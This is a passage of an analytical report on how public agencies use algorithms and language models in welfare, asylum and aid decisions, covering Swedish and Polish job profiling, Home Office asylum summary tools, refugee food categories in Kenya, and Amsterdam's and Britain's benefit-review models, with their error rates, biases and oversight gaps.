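Polish jobseekers had no legal right to learn how the software had profiled them. Sweden's employment service did explain its decisions, and Berman (2024) compared the wording of its letters with the process behind them in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*. The letters concern Prepare and Match, a support programme launched in 2020. A neural network used 26 kinds of personal information and data about the person's postal area to estimate their chance of finding work within six months. The software then combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and classed them as too near to the job market, suitable for the programme or too far away.

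A letter offering a place stated that the agency had compared the person's information with statistics. It named four factors that had contributed "in your case", such as city of residence and working time, but did not give their values or show whether each had counted for or against the person. It also left out the cut-offs between the three outcomes, which the agency adjusted partly to keep enrolment within its budget. Someone could therefore move from "suitable" to "too far away" without any change in their life, and they could not tell this from the letter.

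The list of factors was not very faithful either. The template always put length of unemployment first, whatever its weight in the case. A method called LIME ranked the rest by fitting a much simpler model that approximated the network for similar people. But LIME covered only the estimated chance of finding work, and the final outcome also depended on the length of unemployment. In Berman's example, a 50-year-old out of work for two weeks is classed as too near to the job market. Age has lowered the estimated chance of finding work, which should place the person further from the market, yet the letter would list age among the reasons for the result.

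Caseworkers saw a similar list of ten factors, and some told earlier researchers that they could not tell what had determined a decision. Their instructions were mainly to follow the recommendation and not to edit the generated text, although the letter carried a caseworker's signature. To overturn a refusal, a caseworker had to contact a special working group, which rarely allowed exceptions. This was harder than writing a justification, as in Poland, because the caseworker needed someone else's consent.

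Berman contrasts these letters with one from Sweden's social insurance agency. The letter explains that the agency is lowering a claimant's benefit because they have worked 24 hours a week for over three months, and half compensation requires working capacity to be reduced by at least half. The claimant can dispute the hours or argue that they do not show an improvement. Estonia's employment tool, described in *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024), also gives advisers more information. It predicts the chance of finding a job within 180 days and identifies the factors that influence it.

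The Swedish agency's own tests do not support the usual excuse for vague explanations, which is that accurate models are too complicated to explain. A simple linear model was 66 per cent accurate, against 68 per cent for the network, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74 per cent. Berman analysed the letters without testing them on jobseekers, so the study shows what readers could not learn from them but not how readers reacted.

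### A British tool that recommends the next action

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The ministry told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that IPIC applies rules to case records and recommends which action staff should consider next, so they do not have to search for it. The ICO's *Home Office* (2024), a decision on a request for the rules, allowed the ministry to withhold parts of them under an exemption that protects immigration controls, so outsiders cannot fully test what the rules select for.

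Privacy International, a campaign group, says officials using IPIC must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one without giving reasons. Neither the ministry's description nor the regulator's summary of its decision confirms this. If Privacy International is right, IPIC has the same imbalance as the Polish system, and an official who is unsure and short of time will usually accept the recommendation.

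One reasonable argument for making people justify overrides is that written reasons might have made it harder for Boston's housing staff to favour their traditional clientele. But reviewers can also do harm by agreeing with the tool, and a rule that covers only overrides leaves no record of why they agreed. An agency could instead require a short reason for every override and for a random sample of acceptances. Staff would probably write some of these mechanically, but an auditor could still compare them with the file.

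### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has also introduced two tools for asylum decisions, both built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the ministry's policy notes to answer questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool recommends an outcome, unlike systems in which a language model writes the reasons for a recommendation.

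The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of a summary tool and a search tool between May and December 2024. The summary tool was tested in two offices over two eight-week periods. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first period and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The search tool was tested in two other offices, where 50 people used it and 30 did not. The Home Office chose the offices because they were available, and participants reported their own times.

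Users of the summary tool spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without the tool. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Of the 39 people who answered the survey about it, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately.

Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without the tool. This protected the applicants, but because the specialists had already removed the bad summaries they found, the pilot could not show whether decision-makers would have noticed them. Even so, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. This figure seems to come from a survey that only 26 people answered, so it represents about six people.

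Quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld similar proportions with and without each tool. The evaluation does not give the sample size. It reports that no interviewee thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people can misjudge this, as one of Allegheny County's call screeners did.

The ministry recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full launch and monitoring them closely afterwards. By November 2025 every asylum decision-maker could use the search tool, according to the Home Office's *Asylum* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. The summary tool launched fully in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a digital rights campaigner and a university researcher. They report that the ministry does not tell applicants about the tools or let them correct a summary of their interview. Caseworkers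 have no duty to check the output against the original, and the only oversight mechanism the briefing identifies is a feedback inbox. The ministry says it has completed equality assessments but, according to the briefing, it has not published them.

Alsherif and Deen want the government to suspend both tools. The Open Rights Group, where Alsherif works, had already published a legal opinion in March 2026 that concluded the tools are probably unlawful. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates, the Home Office pointed to the specialists' check during the pilot, in another answer headed *Asylum*. That check measured the tool as it was in 2024 and doesn't show how often summaries are wrong now, since a newer version could be better or worse.

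### Why a summary is harder to check than a score

When a risk score is wrong, the reviewer may still have the evidence that contradicts it, as staff in Allegheny County did, but anyone who relies on a summary reads it instead of the evidence. The legal opinion, as quoted by the immigration law service EIN, includes a similar objection, that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider".

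Suppose an applicant says early in the interview that the police held him for two days after a protest. Thirty pages later in the transcript, he mentions that they asked for his brother's address and came to the house again the following week. The summary reads: "Detained once for two days after a protest; released without charge." This is true and consistent with the rest of the file, but it leaves out the best evidence that the police are still looking for the family. A decision-maker has no reason to search the transcript for details missing from the summary.

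The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot version to keep the tool simple, and some users said that this reduced the time they saved. Page references would let a decision-maker check quickly whether the applicant said what the summary attributes to him. They would not help with the brother's address, because a missing statement has no reference, so someone would still have to read the transcript to find omissions.

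The Home Office responds that the summary is an aid and replaces no stage of the process. The transcript remains available, and a decision-maker who conducted the interview may remember what the summary omits. People also miss things when they read 50 pages in a hurry, so it is fair to compare the tool with ordinary reading. But the tool saves time largely because people spend less time on the transcript, which is where they would find the summary's mistakes. A better trial would leave some faulty summaries in a set of practice cases, then compare how many mistakes decision-makers found with the summary and with the transcript alone.

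The search tool carries less of this risk. It gives references, and its designers intended decision-makers to open the full policy note before relying on an answer. The same note also applies to every applicant from a given country, so anyone who spots a mistake can warn everyone else who uses it. Only the people handling a case are likely to notice an error in its interview summary.

### Language models and long case files

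A Canadian study suggests that such errors may be more common in complicated cases. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1, to summarise each of 6,031 case notes from 100 families, then to classify from the summary whether the family was making progress on a goal in its service plan. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

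The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for cases lasting up to 145 days, 0.40 for those lasting 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for longer ones. The model's main fault was marking irrelevant notes as progress. It did this with 27 per cent of irrelevant notes in the shortest cases and 47 per cent in the 233-to-387-day group. It also missed 13 to 15 per cent of relevant notes in cases of every length.

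Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. For example, one goal was for a parent to use mental health services, and a note recorded that she was in a hospital, identified only by its initials, and had been put on a "Form 1". The model did not connect this with mental health. Other mistakes arose because the researchers had removed names to protect families. The model often credited one parent with something the other had done, while a human reader could usually tell from context who was meant.

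A larger model would probably avoid many of these errors, but it would not settle the cases where the professionals were unsure. In one, the plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but they quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated herself. Agency staff saw reasons both for and against counting this as progress. In the longest cases, plans also went out of date when a new crisis, such as a parent's arrest, made the old goals irrelevant.

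The agency's staff still saw value in using language models to find themes across thousands of notes, where a worker can open the original note before acting. Moon and colleagues did not test summaries of asylum interviews, and their model was much weaker than the best ones available. But their results are a reason to measure errors separately for long and complicated files. The Home Office evaluation gives a single figure, 9 per cent, for interviews of every length.

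## Rationing food and cash in Kenya, Jordan and Togo

An asylum official can check a summary against the transcript, but aid programmes rarely have a record of household income to check, because many of the people they serve earn money informally. The programmes instead estimate who is poor from things that are easier to observe, and use those estimates to ration food or cash.

### Estimating poverty without income records

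A common method is the proxy means test. *Household Registration*, a document from Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme (HSNP), describes it as a way to estimate monthly consumption from simple questions about a household and its members. Consumption means what people eat and use, including food they grow themselves, and governments use it to judge whether a household is poor.

Measuring consumption properly takes a long interview, so surveyors do it only for a sample of households. They also record traits that are quick to check, such as the number of children, the type of roof and whether anyone owns a phone. A regression then finds the weights b that best predict consumption from these traits:

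predicted consumption = b₀ + b₁ × (number of children) + b₂ × (metal roof) + b₃ × (owns a phone) + …

Everyone else answers only the quick questions. The programme calculates a prediction for each household, ranks the households by it and pays those below a cut-off.

The table shows monthly consumption per person, in dollars, for ten invented households. In this example, a household is poor if its actual consumption is less than $50 per person, so A to E are poor.

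| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Predicted | 35 | 42 | 58 | 48 | 66 | 47 | 56 | 62 | 75 | 90 |

The programme has only the second row, so it ranks F ahead of C, D and E, although they are poor and F is not. The number of mistakes of each kind depends on the cut-off.

| Pay if prediction is below | Households paid | Exclusion errors | Inclusion errors |
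|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 2 | 3 (C, D, E) | 0 |
| $50 | 4 | 2 (C, E) | 1 (F) |
| $60 | 6 | 1 (E) | 2 (F, G) |
| $70 | 8 | 0 | 3 (F, G, H) |

Each rise in the cut-off brings in one more poor household and one more that is not poor. Because the budget is fixed at $240 a month, the payment also falls, from $120 each for two households to $30 each for eight. Only a better prediction could both leave out fewer poor households and include fewer that are not poor.

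Suppose E's high prediction comes mostly from a metal roof that a charity paid for. The form is accurate and the arithmetic is right, but the formula still excludes E at every cut-off except the highest. Targeting guidance from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) separates design errors from implementation errors, and E's exclusion is a design error. If a clerk had typed "metal" for a house with a thatched roof, that would be an implementation error, which a visitor could correct by checking the form against the house.

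Some programmes add local knowledge to the formula. The second phase of the Hunger Safety Net Programme aimed to pay the poorest 100,000 households in four northern Kenyan counties. Oxford Policy Management's *Assessment of Programme Targeting* describes how the programme combined a proxy means test with a ranking by the community. Neighbours would probably know who paid for E's roof, though they might favour their friends.

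### Four categories in Kenya's refugee camps

One of those four counties, Turkana, contains Kakuma refugee camp and the Kalobeyei settlement. These and the Dadaab camps near Somalia house most of Kenya's roughly 836,000 refugees. For years WFP gave everyone there the same level of support. In August 2025 it introduced differentiated assistance, which sorts households into four categories with different rations. WFP developed the system with the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services.

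The agencies' main argument is their shrinking budget. *The Ramifications of Aid Cuts on Refugee Lives* (Ikanda and Owiso, 2026) reports that the United States had provided 70 per cent of WFP's funding in Kenya before it suddenly withdrew in 2025. WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* puts the overall drop in funding at 35 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of refugees had grown from around 500,000 to 843,000 in five years, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Refugees in Kenya at risk of hunger*. In June WFP stopped all cash payments and cut food to 32 per cent of the minimum food basket, the operation's lowest level ever. The basket is the agencies' measure of what a person needs to eat, and in 2024 it cost 2,500 Kenyan shillings a month, or a little under $20.

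The agencies had planned the change before the worst of the cuts, partly to encourage refugees to support themselves. The table gives the categories, the share of refugees in each and the ration as a percentage of the basket.

| Category | Share of refugees | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: highly vulnerable | 29% | 40% | 60% |
| 2: limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20% | 40% |
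| 3: partly self-reliant | 16% | Nothing | 20%, as cash |
| 4: self-reliant | 4% | Nothing | Nothing |

### How households got their category

The World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026) gives the fullest official account. Over 18 months, more than 6,000 refugees took part in discussions about what separates households that can meet their basic needs from those that cannot. The agencies then drew on a government household registry, business licences, employment data, lists of traders and dates of arrival. Ikanda and Owiso list some of the resulting criteria. Households counted as vulnerable if they were new arrivals, had a severely malnourished child, had no income and many dependants, or were headed by someone disabled, chronically ill or elderly, or by a woman with no formal education.

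These accounts describe criteria that people chose and that were then applied to records. They mention neither a model that learned from data nor a proxy means test, so Kenya appears to have used fixed rules. Because the accounts do not explain how the rules weighed one criterion against another, an outsider cannot work out from a family's details which category it should be in.

The method resembles the score-card described in UNHCR's *Targeting Methods* (2024), a set of training slides. In a score-card, the organisations involved agree on the indicators and weights. The slides say that this approach has the support of the partners who took part and needs no econometrics specialist, but that the choice of criteria and weights is not fully transparent and the result is hard to validate. An auditor can measure the error in a proxy means test by comparing its predictions with consumption, but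 can't make a similar check on "partly self-reliant" unless someone first defines the term.

The data were also weak. In its June brief, WFP (2025) reported that it and UNHCR had refined the categories using the government registry, which covered 102,177 refugee households. A month earlier, WFP (2025) had put the number at 138,056. An auditor would have to account for the difference of nearly 36,000 households before testing anything else. According to Ikanda and Owiso, the Kenyan government acknowledged that the scheme was going ahead without adequate economic data and promised a better database for the second phase. In *Kenya's differentiated assistance in securing sustainable support for refugees and asylum seekers*, Omondi (2025), an assistant director at Kenya's national human rights commission, also blames poor data, along with consultations that refugees and critics considered inadequate.

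### Who lost their food

In August, WFP gave food to 512,887 people, or 69 per cent of the camps' population, which is exactly the share in categories 1 and 2 (WFP, 2025). The 31 per cent who received none were the 20 per cent in categories 3 and 4 and another 11 per cent who had no category because the exercise had not reached them. Some of the uncategorised people had moved elsewhere and may not have needed a ration in the camps. But up to about a third of those who received none had lost their food without anyone judging them able to cope.

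Some people in category 3 may have been there for a similar reason. MacDonald (2025) interviewed 18 refugee leaders in each of three rounds for *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*. She reports that many people in this category had declined the earlier assessment because they feared it was a step towards forced Kenyan citizenship. Their refusal to answer questions may have been mistaken for self-reliance.

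Outdated records may also have affected who received aid. Dominic Longolol worked in Kakuma as an interpreter for the Kenya Red Cross until budget cuts ended his job. He told the magazine D+C that his family was still placed in category 4 and received nothing, and that nobody explained the criteria to him. If the employment data still listed his job, the aid cuts that reduced the ration had also made his record wrong.

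Few people in the camps have jobs like that one. The World Bank's survey found that the share of camp refugees in work or self-employment fell from 13 per cent in 2022–23 to 6 per cent in 2024. This suggests that many households in the two upper categories depended on a single income that could easily disappear. It does not prove that putting 20 per cent in those categories was wrong, because one earner can support several people and some families receive money from relatives abroad.

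### Appeals

Refugees could challenge their category through a system run jointly by WFP, UNHCR and the Department of Refugee Services. WFP's annual report lists more than 12,000 complaints after the categorisation, and 102 government and partner staff trained to handle them. These appeals matter a great deal because UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts.

By the end of August, some households had moved into more vulnerable categories after appealing, and WFP planned an extra distribution for them in September. The number of complaints does not show how many families this helped. WFP also reports that it closed 99 per cent of the 19,654 cases in its general feedback system that year, but staff can close a case by explaining why they refused a request. To judge the appeals, one would need to know how many households changed category, in which direction, and how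 long each waited.

Yahya, a researcher who has lived in Kakuma as a refugee for more than a decade, writes that there was no structured, accessible or timely way to appeal. He found it hard to file a complaint about his own category because he had no income. WFP's monitoring partly supports both sides. Of the people WFP asked, 79 per cent knew how to contact the agency, but only half felt adequately informed about its programmes. People with disabilities submitted fewer than 1 per cent of the feedback cases, although disability was one of the criteria for extra help.

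In October, WFP began a new survey to check for misclassification, especially in category 3, and MacDonald heard that more people were taking part. By then, the agency had used new money from donors to restore a small cash payment to families in that category, whether or not anyone had found a mistake in their files.

### Is an equal ration fairer?

Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck, researchers at Oxford, made the main case against the system in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*. They argue that inclusion errors do little harm in Kakuma, because nearly everyone is poor and families with slightly more are expected to share it. An exclusion error can leave a family with nothing. The family may also lose its credit, because refugees used their aid cards as collateral at local food shops. They add that checking and rechecking everyone's circumstances uses money that could buy food. None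 of the refugees they interviewed supported the new system, including those in category 1.

The figures make it possible to work out roughly what was at stake. In August, 29 per cent of people received 40 per cent of the basket and 40 per cent received 20 per cent of it:

0.29 × 40 + 0.40 × 20 = 19.6

Sharing the same food equally would have given everyone a ration of about 20 per cent, which is what category 2 received. Compared with equal shares, the system doubled the ration of the 29 per cent of people in category 1 by giving nothing to another 31 per cent. Whether this was justified depends on how different those two groups really were. Doubling the food of a disabled widow with no earnings was a good use of it if most families without a ration had other income. But if the categories were little better than guesses, the system left one hungry family with nothing in order to give another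 twice as much.

Bakewell and colleagues concluded from interviews that misclassification was widespread, but interviews cannot show how widespread, and nobody has published an error rate that would settle the question. The World Bank's survey gives some support to their claim about poverty. In 2024, about 85 per cent of refugees in Kakuma and 87 per cent in Kalobeyei were poor on an index that includes schooling, housing and work. But 49 per cent in Kakuma lived on less than $2.15 a day, compared with 72 per cent in Kalobeyei, so there were real differences that a good targeting system could find. Those figures predate the deepest cuts and include the aid that people were still receiving.

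Refugee households in categories 1 and 2 shared their food with neighbours who had none, according to MacDonald. This partly offset the exclusion errors but left the most vulnerable families with less than their ration.

The total amount of aid probably mattered more than how the agencies divided it. In March 2026 about 430,000 camp residents, around two-thirds, faced crisis-level hunger or worse, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Faces Severe Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Crisis Across ASAL Counties* (2026). By the latest count, the number of refugees at that level had fallen to about 351,000. allAfrica's *2.7 Million Kenyans Face Crisis-Level Food Insecurity in ASALs, IPC Report Finds* (2026) attributes the improvement largely to increased food aid and forecasts that floods will push the number back up to 430,000 by January 2027.

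### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan's Takaful programme pays cash to poor families. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs it with support from the World Bank. An algorithm ranks applicants using 57 social and economic indicators, including household size, car ownership and how much electricity and water a family uses.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Automated Neglect* (2023) that several of these indicators are misleading. A family may use a lot of electricity because its appliances are old and inefficient, and a family with a car may need it to fetch water or reach work. The most serious problem was how the algorithm measured household size. It ranked larger families as needier but counted only Jordanian citizens, and Jordanian women cannot pass their nationality to their children. It could therefore count a woman married to a foreigner as having no children when she had five at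 home.

The World Bank defended targeting as a way to get limited money to the poorest families, and Jordan's government defended the ranking. Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to move towards social protection for everyone. As in the invented example, paying more people from the same budget would mean smaller payments, which is a good reason to have some kind of ranking. But the limited budget does not justify leaving a child out of the household count because of the father's nationality, and the programme could change that rule without giving up targeting.

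### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

When the pandemic arrived in 2020, Togo had no national registry of households on which to run a proxy means test. Its government paid emergency cash through a programme called Novissi, and later worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly to extend it to poor rural areas. They used satellite images and survey data to find the poorest districts. Within those districts, a machine-learning model used phone records, such as patterns of calls and messages, to predict who was poorest. The researchers had trained the model on the phone records of people who had also answered survey questions about their living standards.

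Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues (2022) evaluated the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The method identified 47 per cent of the poor people the programme was meant to reach, compared with 33 per cent when the programme chose by area alone. This cut the exclusion error, the share of those people who were missed, from 67 to 53 per cent, a reduction of about a fifth. Compared with other geographic methods, the reduction was as small as 4 per cent. The researchers estimated that the phone model made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than methods based on a full household registry would have made.

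The phone model was a reasonable choice for a government that needed to pay people quickly and could not send surveyors to their homes. It still missed more than half of its target group. Someone without a phone has no call records for the model to use, and the records from a shared phone may describe somebody else. The poorest people are the most likely to lack a phone or share one.

Phone records did less well in Bangladesh. Aiken, Ashraf, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared them with a proxy means test and with community nominations, and found the proxy means test the most accurate. This is compatible with the Togo result, because the Togo team compared its model mainly with choosing recipients by area, which is much easier to beat. An agency that can visit households has little reason to prefer phone records on accuracy alone. It might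 still choose them for a very large programme, where visits would use up money meant for the payments.

### What a field worker could notice

A wrong input is the easiest mistake to find. A field worker in Kakuma could have learned that Longolol no longer had his job by asking him, but could not have told him which category he belonged in without knowing the weights. Someone visiting a family in Jordan could check whether it still owned the car on its record. In Togo, nobody in a village could check the inputs, because they were call records held by phone companies. A field worker who was certain that a woman was poor would have had no entry to correct.

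A missing household is harder to notice because it never appears on a list of cases to review. Workers would learn of the Kenyan families without a category, and the Togolese without phones, only if those people asked for help or somebody went looking. One way to look is to choose shelters at random and check whether the people living in them are in the system. Twenty visits would not measure the share of missing households precisely, but they would probably reveal a gap as large as 11 per cent, since the chance of finding no missing household would then be about 10 per cent.

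A worker can recognise an unsuitable indicator only if she knows that the programme uses it. If a home visitor in Jordan saw five children but her screen showed a household size of one, she might at first assume that a clerk had mistyped the number. After the third such family, she might suspect that the rule was the cause. She could report it, but correcting the number for one mother would break the rule as written.

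Field workers can hardly tell when a cut-off is in the wrong place, because families just above any line look much like families just below it. Even the best possible cut-off will produce painful near misses. Judging a cut-off takes a calculation like the one above for August's rations, plus an estimate of how many families are on the wrong side. Decisions about the cut-off are for the people who control the budget, and the most a field worker can contribute is an honest count of the near misses.

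AllotNet, a proposal from November 2026, tries to make the allocation model readable, so that people can follow how it divides the aid. A readable model would have helped most with the unsuitable indicators, and it might have let a worker in Kakuma tell Longolol how losing his job should affect his aid. So far, its developers have tested it on computer-generated households. That makes errors easy to count, because the developers know how poor every household is. But some real families refuse surveys because they fear being forced to take Kenyan citizenship, and real records go out of date. The generated data includes such problems only if someone programs them in. A field trial would have to test whether workers who can read the model find more of its mistakes.

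## Choosing which benefit claims to investigate in Amsterdam and Britain

An aid programme rarely hears about the households its formula misses, and a benefits agency that uses software to pick claims for investigation has a similar problem. Although an official can count how many of her own investigations found nothing, nobody investigates the other claims, so the agency does not learn how many contain mistakes, including underpayments that a check would have corrected. The official still decides each case the software picks, but even if she decides it well, the claimant has already had to hand over bank statements or explain who lives in their home.

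### How Amsterdam's Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing a selection tool called Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke. Until then, a caseworker read each new welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the software to do the first screening, refer fewer people to investigators and make a larger share of those referrals correctly.

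The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

total = f₁(assets) + f₂(previous benefits) + f₃(number of addresses) + …

The software turned the total into a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Because the model mostly adds up the effects of individual facts, anyone can see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. An explanation can therefore be far more faithful to the model than the letters sent to Swedish jobseekers were.

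In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam promised that the tool would show which data had led to a flag. One enforcement officer would then check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and an official from another department would decide on the benefit. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. Officials could still refer an application that the tool had not flagged.

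Suppose the screen showed that having four addresses in two years had added most to someone's score. The officer could check whether the addresses were right, but could not tell whether people who move often make more mistakes on their forms or whether earlier investigators had been harder on them. The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. More than half of the training cases carried that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

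### Four measures of the same model

The audit gives these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

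Three of the measures suggest that the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last one because flags on them were more often mistaken.

A better model would not remove this conflict. The figures imply that investigators considered about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Imagine a model that, regardless of nationality, flags 60 per cent of the applications worth investigating and 30 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants it would make 282 correct flags and 159 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants it would make 358 correct flags and 121 wrong ones, so 25 per cent would be wrong. When the underlying rates differ, a model that treats the groups equally on one measure will treat them unequally on another. And if investigators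 had judged one group too harshly, none of the four measures would show it, because all of them are calculated on the assumption that the investigators were right.

Amsterdam decided that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group, since that spreads the burden of pointless investigations evenly. The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, which experts reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

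To correct the model, the city retrained it, giving more weight to past cases of Western nationals whose applications had needed investigation and non-Western nationals whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite combinations. This almost closed the gap in wrongful flags, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Full-time parents, who already fared worse than other applicants, fell further behind.

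### The clients' council and the live pilot

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The city removed age and some other variables after hearing the council's objections. In March 2022, the council still called for the project to stop. It argued that a fraud rate of only about 3 per cent of applications did not justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. A fairer model would not have met that objection, which was to scoring applicants at all.

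Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The city's own account of the pilot, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. In it, the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias test was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the code and data behind it. They also offer a plausible cause: a model trained on mostly suspicious cases will flag too many ordinary applicants unless someone raises the cut-off.

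However, the city may have been right to call the bias test inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 108 of the men and 132 of the women, which is 22 per cent more. A gap at least that large would appear about 9 per cent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A pilot of this size could not reliably distinguish moderate bias from chance.

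Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the tool did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It then returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own unfairness. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory.

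### What outsiders could test

Few agencies have made a selection tool as easy to examine as Amsterdam did. The city gave the journalists its code, documentation and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data. The city then returned only totals for each group. With these totals, the journalists could track the bias from the first model to the pilot. They also found the problem with parents, which the city had missed because it had never compared applicants with and without children.

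The arrangement depended on trusting the city to run the tests honestly. When staff reran parts of the analysis, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from the city's published bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

Amsterdam last edited its register entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry lists the tool as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating. Someone who read only the register would learn what went into the model and how officials were supposed to check it, but not that it had performed worse than hoped in practice.

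### What a 21 per cent hit rate means

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks claims on a much larger scale. Its Targeted Case Reviews, which began in 2022, examine existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff ask the claimant for evidence, conduct an interview and correct the payment if necessary. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found an error. This gives the precision of the selection, meaning the share of selected cases that really had a problem:

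precision = 243,600 ÷ 1,149,940 = 21%

The other 906,340 reviews found nothing wrong. The 21 per cent includes honest mistakes and people who were receiving too little, so it is not a fraud rate.

Whether 21 per cent is good depends on how common errors are among all claims. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims, reviews 100 and finds 21 errors. If 150 of the 1,000 claims contain an error, a random choice would have found about 15, so the selection method helps. If 240 contain one, a random choice would have found about 24 and worked better. The reviewing staff see 21 errors in both situations, although the office misses 129 in the first and 219 in the second.

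The real figures are close to the worse situation. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 per cent of reviews found an error in 2024–25, while the department's separate test of randomly chosen claims found errors in 24 per cent. The department replied that the random test counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. That is a fair point, but the department also sends some randomly chosen claims through the same review process. It could show how much the targeting adds by publishing how often those reviews find errors and how large the errors are.

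### The trial of a model to select claims

Those reviews used rules that analysts had derived from data. In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims. The 21 per cent figure predates the trial, so it does not measure the new model's performance. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said officials would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The department also promised that its staff would always make the decision on a selected claim.

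That promise matters to anyone whose payment might change, but it doesn't help people whose reviews find no error, because the harm to them comes from being selected. This group could be large. The government has extended the reviews to 2031 and is adding Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The best-documented of these tools is a model that has screened requests for Universal Credit advances (loans to people waiting for their first payment) since May 2022. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups to staff in 2024–25, and how often staff then refused the request. The department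 counts a refusal as a correct referral. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
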